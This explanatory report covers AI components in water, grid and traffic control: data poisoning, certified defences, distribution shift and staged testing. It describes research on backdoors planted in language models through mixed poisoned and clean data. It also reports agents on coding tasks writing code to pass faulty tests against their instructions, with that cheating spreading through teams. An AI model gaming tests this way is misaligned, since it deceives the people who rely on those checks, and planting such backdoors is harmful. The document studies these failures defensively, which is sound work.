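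Screening can remove accurate data, because some extreme readings are real. Demand in a heatwave or pressure during a burst main lies far from the median, and a model that never learned from such days is likely to do badly on the next one. Someone who knows the plant should therefore check flagged readings before the company discards them. The median also doesn't help when most of the recent data is wrong, as it would be for a detector that retrains every week on one drifting gauge.

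Poisoned records are not always outliers either. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied an attack whose samples lie near the average of a normal category. They built four defences based on other signs, such as samples being unusually close together, and two achieved perfect scores in tests on standard image datasets. However, these tests covered one known attack, and a utility would not know in advance which attack to expect.

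### Harmless records that do harm together

Language model developers screen text for harmful content, often with another model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass such a screen and still make a small research model misbehave.

A screen can also fail because it examines records separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. In one experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated output. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German.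 When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists lead the model to link German to the name Michael rather than to the number task. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so training can link German to either, and it tends to link it to the task. The clean lists rule out that link because they contain the same task without the German influence. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier trained on mislabelled digits marked with a white patch. When the team added correctly labelled digits without the patch, the share of patched test digits that the classifier misread as a 7 rose from 9.8% to 60.5%.

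The NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. This works for the simple pressure detector but is much less reliable for language models, as the experiments by Souly and colleagues also suggested. The type of clean data matters too. In the German experiment, lists that closely resembled the poisoned ones produced the backdoor, but general instructions and answers did not.

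Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, poisoned data they made themselves and mostly a light form of fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker or absent in the large models that vendors sell. Their result is still a good reason to test the model trained on the combined data as well as each batch of data. For example, a utility that merges maintenance reports from three contractors might approve each set and miss a problem that arises only when they are combined. The researchers suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a contractor's own template, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

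### Guarantees and what they cost

Unlike screening, certified defences provide a mathematical guarantee that a limited amount of poisoning would not have changed a particular output. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains this guarantee by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part and taking the models' most common answer. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part by its content alone, so adding or removing a record affects only one model.

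Suppose 50 models classify a road sign, with 38 votes for "stop" and seven for the runner-up. Each poisoned record can move at most one vote from "stop" to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 31 by two. Fifteen records would still leave "stop" ahead by 23 votes to 22, so the answer is safe against any 15 additions or removals. Altering a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

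The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi tested it on 39,209 training images of German traffic signs. With 50 models, the vote was correct for 89.2% of test images. For half of the test images, it was guaranteed to stay correct if up to 20 training images were added or removed. With 100 models, each had only about nine images of each type of sign to learn from. Accuracy fell to 55.9%, and the guarantee for half of the test images fell to four additions or removals.

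Guarantees require a much smaller loss of accuracy when only the labels are in doubt. In a second version, every model learned from all the images but only from its own share of the labels. With 400 models, accuracy was 95.8%, and half of the test images were guaranteed safe against 176 wrong labels. This version might suit a utility that trusts its own sensor readings but hired a contractor to label them.

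These numbers are small for a plant. A gauge that reports once a minute produces 10,080 readings a week, so protection against 20 bad records would not cover one bad week. An engineer could assign data to the models in whole weeks, and the guarantee would then cover a number of bad weeks instead of single readings, but a year has only 52 weeks to divide among the models. NSA also recommends combining several distinct models, which may limit the damage from poisoning, but this kind of guarantee does not apply if those models share training data.

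Newer methods certify a single model trained in the ordinary way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates the range of values that each parameter could have reached under any permitted change to the data. If every model within those ranges gives the same answer, no permitted change could have altered that answer. The faster version typically less than doubles the training time, but the ranges can grow too wide to guarantee anything, and useful results often require shorter training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method that gives exact results for standard training.

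However, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding exactly how many wrong labels it takes to change one answer is NP-complete, even for very simple models, so no known method is fast in every large case. For now, certification is mainly an option for small models that a utility trains itself. It also guarantees only that an answer would stay the same, not that it is correct.

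### Retraining and earlier versions

Operators need to test every new model on data that the training software cannot access and few people can change. For a utility, the best test data comes from periods that engineers have checked against other instruments, because corrupted test data can hide the same corruption in the model. The NSA wants no overlap between training and test data. For sensor records, operators need to set aside whole weeks or incidents, because readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical. Even tests on clean data are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

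A system that retrains itself on live data can bypass all these checks. It is safer for the software to prepare a candidate model that goes into service only after a named person approves its test results. That person should compare it with a fixed reference as well as with last week's version. With the drifting gauge, each weekly update looks harmless, but comparing the alarm limit with the previous year's would reveal the rise.

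The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't justify closing an investigation. The attacker in Kravchik's study prepared the detector with false readings before the main attack, and even without an attack, a slow change may come from a failing gauge that needs replacing.

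The company should also keep each approved model, along with its hash, settings and training data. If it finds that a model was trained on bad data, the quickest remedy is often to go back to an older one, but the latest backup may have the same fault. If the gauge failed on 3 March, the company needs the last model trained entirely on earlier data, which it can find in the provenance record.

### Bought-in models

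A utility that buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it has to rely largely on documents and contract terms. CISA advises operators to ask vendors for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's software components, and for details of where any AI models run. A group of G7 cybersecurity agencies has discussed extra entries for AI. The most useful would probably be the base model, its version and the datasets used to train it. A utility could then check whether it is affected by a poisoned dataset, but only after researchers have discovered the poisoning.

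NSA also suggests requiring vendors to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate doesn't cover compromised data that is still undetected. Nobody has a reliable method for cleaning web-scale data, and NSA calls the task "a best-effort endeavor". A utility should therefore also ask how the vendor filtered its data and what tests showed that the filtering worked.

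The contract can cover what happens after delivery. Most of these terms follow CISA's advice:

| Subject | What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | Limits on training with the utility's data, and on where the vendor stores it | The data may reveal how the plant works |
| Faults | Notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action | Other customers may discover the fault first |
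| Model changes | Notice before an update, and the option to keep the current version | The utility's tests apply only to the version it tested |
| Connection | The ability to run on site without constant internet access | An outage or intrusion at the vendor could reach the plant |
| Disabling | Control over when AI features are on or off | The operator may need to stop them quickly |

*Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, warns that an AI system may retrain on the data its users enter. A utility's readings could then leave traces in a model that other customers use, and those customers' bad data could affect the utility. The right to disable AI features is of little use if the equipment cannot work without them, so the utility should try switching them off before it accepts delivery.

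Foreign control of a vendor adds a legal risk to the technical ones. CISA points out that a company based abroad may have to obey its government even when this harms its customers. CISC advises operators to consider who owns or influences a vendor and whether foreign law could force it to disclose sensitive data. Running the model on the utility's own computers, with no outside connection, largely prevents such disclosure, but it does not remove a backdoor planted before delivery. A domestic vendor may also have built its product on a foreign model, so the utility should ask where the model came from as well as where the vendor is based.

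### What a small water utility can do

A water company with five operators and no data scientists does not have the staff to train 50 models and count their votes. Its first decision is whether it needs AI, and CISA advises operators to consider established tools first. An ordinary alarm set at 5.3 bar is not trained on data, so bad data cannot change its limit.

If the company does buy an AI component, several protections require little more than staff time. Operators can keep a calibration log and calculate the tank's daily water balance in a spreadsheet. Once a month, somebody can copy the readings to a drive, use free software to calculate the file's hash in seconds, write the hash in a paper logbook and lock the drive away. The company can ask the vendor to turn off automatic retraining, or to hold each update until an operator has tried it on a few weeks of trusted readings, and to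 keep the previous version available.

NSA recommends against using web-crawled datasets unless the operator has the resources to check them, which most small utilities lack. CISC suggests weighing local hosting against a cloud service. Local hosting keeps the data in house, but someone has to maintain the computer, and a well-run cloud service may be safer than a neglected local computer.

A small utility can seldom change a large vendor's standard contract, although several utilities buying together may have more success. A utility buying alone can still put the questions in the table to each vendor in writing and compare the answers. If a vendor cannot explain how to turn the AI off, the utility would probably do better to buy a conventional controller.

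## Why AI components behave unpredictably outside tested conditions

An AI component trained on accurate data can still fail in service, because no test covers every condition it will meet. Suppose the water company tests its demand model on last year's readings and finds an average error of 3%. That figure holds for days like last year's, but may not hold when a factory opens, a sensor begins to misread or the vendor replaces the model. All these failures appear on a control-room screen as a wrong number, but their causes differ, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

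### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. A model learns patterns that held in the past and keeps applying them after they stop holding. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes distribution shift as a main obstacle to using learned traffic-signal controllers on real roads. Electricity forecasters faced an extreme case in March 2020, when governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home.

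*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) measured how lockdown affected forecasts of French electricity demand. All three researchers worked at EDF, the country's main electricity provider. Their standard model, of the type EDF relied on, forecasts national demand for each half-hour from the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019. Over the next six and a half months, its average error was 1.39%. In the first month of lockdown, the error rose to 4.83%, and the model kept overestimating demand.

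The model's inputs included the previous day's demand, so they reflected the drop. But the model had also learned how demand normally changes from day to day, including the usual jump on Monday, when offices and factories reopen. During the lockdown every day came to resemble a Saturday, so the jump the model added on Mondays was far too large.

At first, experts had to correct the forecasts. Obst and colleagues then tested ways for the model to adjust automatically, by moving part of the way towards the actual demand after each forecast. Suppose demand falls by 15% overnight and stays there. If each day's correction removes half of the remaining error, the error is below 2% after three days. If each correction removes only a tenth, the error is still about 7% after a week. Fast correction is a drawback in normal times, because the model then also follows random ups and downs. The team used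 a Kalman filter, a standard method that makes larger corrections when the model's current settings are more uncertain. They set the filter to treat those settings as highly uncertain at the start of the lockdown, so the model adapted quickly then and more slowly afterwards.

The team also borrowed from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, by applying the changes seen in Italian demand to the French model. The table gives the average percentage error of several methods:

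| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, reset at lockdown | not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Changes copied from Italy | not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted blend of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Italian data helped most on the first two days, when there was hardly any French lockdown data. Later, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, so copying it made the forecasts worse. The blend adjusted by giving more weight to whichever forecasts had recently been most accurate. Treating every day as a Saturday gave a poor forecast by itself, but it was too low when the others were too high, so including it cut the blend's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

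These figures slightly overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the team used actual temperatures, which a real forecaster would not have known in advance, and chose the methods after seeing what kind of shock had occurred. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) describes a similar recovery after researchers updated forecasting models with new observations and added data on people's movements. However, knowing the cause of a shift doesn't always make it easy to model. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), which covers longer-range forecasts for France and Germany, reports that the drop in load during lockdown remained hard to capture even with the lockdown dates supplied afterwards.

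### Slow drift and missing events

Many changes are slower than the lockdown and easier to overlook. Model drift is the loss of accuracy over time as equipment, demand or surroundings change. If the town's water use grows by 2% a year, a model that nobody retrains will forecast about 6% too little after three years, even though no single day looked unusual. Traffic engineers use the word "ageing" for the same problem in conventional systems, where traffic patterns move away from the ones that fixed signal timings were meant for.

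Operators can measure how far conditions have moved from those in the training data without waiting for the model to fail. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, count the vehicles making each turn at a junction in five-minute intervals, then count how many intervals differ substantially from the training data. They created 20 simulated traffic patterns, set up controllers for each and tried every controller on all 20. Journeys tended to take longer when more intervals differed, with both conventional and learned controllers. A city that already counts vehicles could use such a measure as a warning that its signal controller is out of date.

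Retraining deals with drift if the new conditions last long enough to supply data, but it cannot help with events missing from the data. Obst and colleagues note that demand models usually learn from three to five years of history. If a certain kind of ice storm strikes once in 20 years on average, the chance that five years of records contain none is e^(−5/20), or about 78%. Even if the records contain one, it accounts for a few dozen of more than 40,000 hours, so it has little influence on the trained model.

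A model's behaviour in such conditions is hard to predict. Sharma and Pursiainen write that an AI system without adequate rules for a situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They doubt that better technology will remove the problem, because some crises are of a kind nobody has imagined.

### How a good average hides bad hours

Suppose a grid operator keeps spare capacity equal to 5% of demand and must choose between two demand forecasting models. Model A's forecast is 2% too low every hour. Model B's is 1% too low in all but 20 hours of the year, when it is 10% too low. Model B's average error is 1.02%, about half of model A's, so it would rank higher in most comparisons. But its errors exceed the spare capacity in those 20 hours, while model A's never do. Those hours are also likely to be among the coldest or hottest, because extreme hours are rare in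 the training data. Even the French lockdown would barely show in an annual average, since one month at 4.83% error and eleven at 1.39% average about 1.7%.

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) reports the same pattern in language-model agents. Its test simulates a local electricity network after a fault. Protective equipment has cut off the damaged section, and the agent has to operate switches to restore power to as many customers as possible, using reports that may be incomplete or wrong. A score of 0 means the agent matched the best plan the researchers' search found, and 1 means it did no better than taking no action.

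Each of the five models matched the best plan in at least half of its attempts. In the worst 5% of attempts, however, each scored at least 0.81, which means it achieved little or nothing. The models' average scores were only 0.08 to 0.15, so a utility that looked only at the averages would prepare for small mistakes when it should prepare for occasional complete failures.

### Objectives that leave something out

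An optimiser can do exactly what its designers asked and still cause problems. If a water company scores a pump controller only on its electricity bill, the controller may let the tank run nearly empty every evening and refill it overnight, when electricity is cheaper. This lowers the bill but leaves little water in reserve for a fire. The controller has not malfunctioned, and it would pass a test that used the same score.

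*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild example of this problem in a controller trained to minimise the total delay at a simulated crossroads. In one test, drivers making either of two left turns waited slightly longer than under conventional control. Only about 60 vehicles an hour made each turn, so their delays hardly affected the total. The longer waits might be acceptable, unless one of the turns is a route to a hospital.

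A score can also reward a strategy that would be useless on real equipment. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in which a program must keep a simulated grid running while an opponent disconnects power lines. Under the competition's rules, the opponent abandons an attack on a region if any of the lines it might target there is already out of service. The team therefore added a policy that keeps one line per region switched off. On a real grid, this would not stop a storm, and the missing lines would leave less spare capacity to cope with it. The team designed this policy and described it as exploiting the benchmark, but a learning algorithm could arrive at something similar by trial and error without anybody noticing.

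Putting every concern into the score does not reliably solve the problem. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained grid controllers with six scoring rules. The best rule rewarded only survival, and its controller kept a small simulated grid running for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 time steps. With a rule that combined several goals, the average peaked at 4,484. An operator might do better to keep the goal simple and enforce the other requirements as fixed limits outside the model.

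### Altered inputs and invented answers

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model misreads them. Unlike poisoning, the attack does not change the training data or the model. A model may combine hundreds of readings into one result. Random errors in those readings mostly cancel out, but an attacker who can choose the errors can make them all push the result in the same direction. Changes too small to notice individually may then add up to a missed fault or a false alarm. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this weakness, because such a combination hardly ever arises by chance. The attacker needs some influence over the model's live inputs and usually some knowledge of how it responds. The basic defence is to compare the result with a reading from an instrument that the attacker does not control.

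Language models can fail on ordinary inputs. They write by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text, usually with some randomness, so their answers vary. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary removed the randomness in their main test, and the models still failed in the cases described above. Language models also invent facts because they are trained to produce plausible text, and a made-up circuit-breaker number looks as plausible as a real one.

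*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites theoretical work arguing that made-up answers are unavoidable because no model of finite size can correctly approximate every computable function. This is a weak basis for a decision about a control room, since the same limit applies to any finite program and doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about circuit breakers. The paper's more practical finding is that accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by about 20 percentage points when the questions were reworded, which suggests that some of the original score came from memorised test questions. A vendor's score on a published test may therefore overstate how well a model will answer an operator's own questions.

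### When the vendor changes the model

An update can change a component's behaviour even when nothing in the plant has changed. Suppose the old version of an alarm assistant handled 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 970. The new version is better overall, but it may have introduced 20 new failures while fixing 40 old ones. Operators who had learned when to distrust the old version would now doubt the new one in cases it handles correctly, and would have no experience of the 20 new failures.

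Small changes to a language model's instructions can also have large effects. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary cut their instructions down to a bare description of the required format, one model's average score worsened by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another's improved by 0.05. Instructions that a utility has tuned for one model may therefore work badly with its replacement. A larger model does not always perform better either. In this test, a model with 7 billion parameters did better than one from the same family with 14 billion. The study is only indirect evidence about updates, because it compared separate models rather than successive versions of one product.

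### Small errors in a closed loop

In closed-loop use, each output affects the next input, so an error can grow. Suppose a learned controller corrects the level of the town's water tank once a day, but learned its job on a larger tank and so adds or removes 2.2 times as much water as it should. If the level starts 10 centimetres too low, the first correction raises it by 22 centimetres, which leaves it 12 too high. The next correction leaves it 14.4 too low. After *n* days the error in centimetres is:

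error = −10 × (−1.2)^n

The rim is one metre above the target level, and the tank overflows on day 13.

More generally, a controller that applies *g* times the right correction multiplies the error by 1 − *g* each time. The error shrinks if *g* is between 0 and 2 and grows if it is larger, so a modest change in the plant can make a tolerable flaw dangerous. A controller with a *g* of 1.8 would overshoot, but the level would settle. If the company then closed off just under a fifth of the tank's floor area for repairs, the same amount of water would change the level by more, *g* would rise to 2.2, and the swings would grow.

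Testing the new controller on past records would not reveal this fault. The records contain the levels that followed the old controller's actions, so each day of the test starts from a sensible level regardless of what the new controller did the day before. Finding the fault requires a simulator or a cautious trial in which the new controller's actions affect the levels it has to handle next.

Closed-loop use can also create distribution shift, because the controller's actions change the conditions it must then handle. If operators always kept the tank between 3 and 4.5 metres, a controller that lets the level fall to 2 metres has no example of how to recover in its training data. On roads, when new signal timings clear one street, some drivers switch to it, and the traffic no longer matches the pattern on which the controller was trained.

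### The power-network competitions

Grid control combines feedback, rare events and a difficult objective. Researchers have used it to test learned controllers since 2019 in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 round, whose sponsors included EPRI and the French grid operator RTE. Entrants wrote programs to keep a simulated grid running for a week in five-minute steps. A program could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations or change the output of power stations. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, which could overload other lines and cause a blackout.

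An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0 and completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing operating costs. In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, entrants did not know what mix of energy sources their programs would face. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06, but nobody earned any of the points for reducing costs.

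In the robustness track, all the leading programs failed to complete the same nine of the 24 test weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was highest. In the adaptability track, they all failed in the same seven of 24 weeks, and in each of these renewables supplied 27% or 32% of the energy. Renewable shares in the training data ranged from 10% to 30%, so the programs struggled just inside that range as well as just outside it.

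Learning also added less than the winning entry suggests. The runner-up in the adaptability track, with 49.32 points, was a simple system that tried up to 200 chosen actions in a simulator. The top ten teams in both tracks simulated actions before taking them, so none relied entirely on what its program had learned. Three years later, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that the best programs still failed in more than 30% of the competitions' test scenarios.

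Results since then depend heavily on grid size and method. In *RL2Grid* (2025), one learned controller had an average survival rate of 99% on a 14-node grid, but no controller exceeded 29% on grids with 36 or 118 nodes. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a program that simulated its options and took the best immediate one kept a 14-node grid safer than a basic learned controller did, though it needed much more computing time. Zetto and colleagues' survival-only controller, which lasted for 98% of the available time on a 14-node grid, also searches through simulated futures before it acts. One of the basic learned controllers they tested lasted for only 1.1% of the time, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing.

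In the 2026 competition, Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of 208 scenarios on a 118-node grid and scored 64.39. Their controller has no learned decision rule. It uses conventional optimisation to find promising actions and simulates each one ten minutes ahead. The score also benefited from the policy of keeping lines switched off, and the rules have changed since 2020, so it does not show a direct improvement on Baidu's. The result does show that an operator can automate this kind of task fairly well without a learned controller, although about one scenario in eleven still failed.

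### Traffic signals and language-model agents

Training on varied data can make a learned controller much more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one version of their traffic controller on a single traffic pattern and another on three. On the familiar pattern, both reduced average delays by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel, compared with conventional signals that respond to waiting vehicles. On a very different pattern, the narrowly trained version caused longer delays than the conventional signals for eastbound traffic, while the version with varied training still did better than the conventional signals in most directions. The study simulated a single junction with perfect vehicle counts, so it did not test what happens when a detector fails.

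Language-model agents tend to fail on particular kinds of problem. *From Detection to Action* (2026) tested agents on responding to faults in an industrial mixing process. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 51 of 60 runs overall, but in only half of the runs with a worn pump and 60% of the runs with a faulty sensor. In the pump runs, it chose all the right equipment but also switched on the failing main pump. Asking it to try again often did not help. In *PowerBench* (2026), several leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled with questions about several devices. Many of the mistakes came after the model had found the right evidence, so better access to data would not have prevented them.

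Agents may also act when they should wait. In *WirelessOpsAgent*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 600 tasks from mobile-network operations. In 400 of these, the right response was to wait, request the data again or ask a person, because some measurements were out of date, missing or contradictory. The models proposed to go ahead in 85.5% to 92.2% of those 400 cases. The researchers then added a program that checked the age, source and consistency of every measurement behind a proposal. The system then went ahead in none of the 400 cases and still approved at least 96% of the actions that deserved approval. The same team wrote both the checks and the rules that defined a right answer, so the perfect blocking is less impressive than it sounds. For an operator, the more useful finding is how often the models proposed acting on bad data.

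Checking proposed actions against physical limits matters as much. In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's restoration test, a separate program blocked 15,706 switching actions that the agents proposed. The researchers later simulated the blocked actions and found that 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. Conventional restoration methods also scored better than the best language model when reports were unreliable. All five language models tested were small and freely available, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better, but this test does not show by how much.

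Systems perform best when the language model leaves the calculation to conventional software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) found that language models failed outright at calculating power flows only when they worked without a solver, a program that computes the flows from physics. *PowerDAG* (2026), a system that supervises an agent's use of such tools, answered 98% of 150 grid-analysis queries correctly with GPT-5.5. At that rate, an engineer who relied on 50 answers would still have a 64% chance of receiving at least one wrong one, if errors are independent. *WaterAdmin* (2026) divides the work in the same way for water networks. Language models may propose physically impossible actions and respond too slowly for live pump control, so they set targets and an optimisation program runs the pumps and valves.

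### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing agents one at a time may miss problems that appear when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. All the tasks were programming problems, and none involved infrastructure. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that would fail or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

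When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as permission. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where it still showed other agents a method that passes the test, and 34% of the agents who saw it went on to cheat.

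The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Early warnings from honest agents also sharply reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next one.

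Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. The closest parallel in infrastructure would be a group of agents that share their work and have to pass an automatic check, such as the agents in EPRI's Raphson. If the check on a planning study contained a mistake, one agent could find a way around the check and the others could copy it. Nobody appears to have tested this publicly, and the large differences between models make the result hard to predict.

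### Comparing AI with conventional controllers and people

Conventional systems and people also fail in ways nobody predicted. The alarm software that stalled at FirstEnergy in 2003 contained no AI. Fixed signal timings become outdated, and Taschin and Tonguz found that unfamiliar traffic slowed journeys under their conventional controller too. Learning does not always make a system more erratic. In a simulated water network, *Gym4ReaL* (2025) found that a learned pump controller behaved more consistently than the rule-based alternatives.

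Human operators also face a form of distribution shift. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, note that some vital tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress narrows people's attention during a crisis. Replacing an AI component with a stressed person and an old controller may not make a plant more predictable.

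One advantage of conventional controllers is that an engineer can read a rule such as "start the pump below 3 metres" and work out what it will do at 2 metres, even if the water has never been that low. Nobody can do this reliably for a large neural network, so its owner has to test how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions. People can recognise that a situation is strange and ask for help, which the language models in Lu's experiment seldom did without an external check.

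Most published comparisons of learned and conventional traffic signal controllers are less fair than they look. Kwesiga and colleagues retuned the conventional signals for every traffic pattern before the test but did not retrain the learned controller. This put the learned controller at a disadvantage it might not face in practice, because a real city may leave its signal timings unchanged for years. Taschin and Tonguz mainly showed that their measure predicts delays more closely for learned controllers than for conventional ones. This does not establish their suggestion that learned controllers deteriorate more sharply in unfamiliar traffic.

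A fair comparison would give each system the same information, decision time and maintenance. It would include faulty sensors and rare events, and measure the harm in the worst cases, how soon anyone noticed and how long recovery took. Each system would keep its usual safeguards, since no operator would run either without them. The water company could test its old controller and a learned one on the same thousand simulated days, including some with jammed sensors, burst mains or record demand, and count the hours in which the tank overflowed or ran dry. If the learned controller cut the electricity bill by 8% but emptied the tank on two days when the old one did not, the company would have to decide whether the saving justified running out of water on those days.

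## How operators test, limit and back up AI components

A water company can find out a good deal about a machine-learned pump controller by simulating a thousand days of operation, but the simulations cannot show what the controller would do on a day unlike any of them. Operators therefore also restrict the conditions in which an AI component may act, and keep a simpler backup ready to take over. Testing alone would not be enough even if conditions never changed, because no practical test can confirm the very low failure rates that hazardous equipment needs.

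### From recorded data to live control

CISA advises operators to start with quick, crude tests on equipment set aside for testing, and then to use more realistic systems that are still separate from the plant. The component should enter the plant only after that. For the pump controller, the stages might be:

| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The controller processes last year's readings | The effects of its own actions |
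| Simulation | It runs a simulated tank, including bursts and jammed sensors | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | It commands a real PLC, which is wired to a simulated tank | Faults in the real pumps and pipes |
| No control authority | It receives live readings, but its commands go only to a log | The effects of its own actions |
| Limited live use | It runs one tank within narrow limits | Rare events, and conditions outside the limits |

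The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI in safety-related systems. It treats simulation and physical tests as complementary. A simulator can create faults that would be too dangerous to cause in a real plant, and the tester always knows the true state of the simulated process. Physical tests reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a control loop. If the water in a tank rises 30 centimetres a minute, a command to stop the inflow that arrives 20 seconds late lets the water rise another 10 centimetres.

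TR 5469 also advises engineers to check the simulator before they rely on it. The water company could simulate a past burst main and see whether the water level falls as fast as it did in the real event.

Tests should include more rare, dangerous events than occur in ordinary operation, but engineers then have to adjust the measured failure rate to reflect how often those events really happen. Suppose 500 of 1,000 simulated days have severe storms, and a controller fails on five of those days and on no others, which is 1% of storm days. If the town it serves has two such days a year, the best estimate is one failure in 50 years. Without the adjustment, five failures in 1,000 days would suggest nearly two a year.

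In shadow mode, the component receives live data but has no control authority, so operators can see how it handles data that is late, missing or badly formatted. A full year of this would cover every season. But the old controller is still running the pumps, so shadow mode doesn't test how the new one responds to the effects of its own decisions. Limited live use is the first test of that. The company might let the new controller run one tank at levels between 3.5 and 4.2 metres on weekday mornings, with an operator approving each action at first. It should decide in advance which results would lead it to widen these limits or end the trial.

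### Validated operating conditions

Test results apply only to the conditions tested. TR 5469 recommends defining these conditions as limits of use, including environment, place and time. For the pump controller, these limits might be two working pumps, demand of 15 to 45 cubic metres an hour, air temperature between −5 and 32 °C, and level readings no more than ten seconds old. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines planned guidance from NIST. Its examples of trustworthy features include monitoring for changes outside a system's "verified regions of validity".

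Software can easily check each of these limits separately, but this misses unusual combinations. Demand of 42 cubic metres an hour is normal on a hot afternoon, and −3 °C is normal in January. The two together may never have occurred in the training data, and probably mean a burst pipe. If a model has ten inputs and engineers divide each into ten ranges, there are ten billion combinations. A year of five-minute readings contains only about 105,000 examples, so nearly all the combinations are missing, including the minority that could occur in a real plant.

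A better monitor measures how much the whole set of readings, and the way they are changing, differs from anything in the training data. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more unusual readings but also causes more false alarms. A monitor that checks every five minutes and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings would interrupt the AI component about twice a week.

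The model's own confidence is a less reliable guide because, as TR 5469 warns, neural networks can be highly confident when they are wrong. Comparing predictions with what happened is more reliable but slower. If the demand forecast has been more than 10% wrong for three hours in a row, something has probably changed, even if every input looks normal. This method works well for a forecasting model, whose errors may do little harm in three hours, but it is too slow for a controller that could flood a tank in five minutes.

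### Why testing cannot show that failures are very rare

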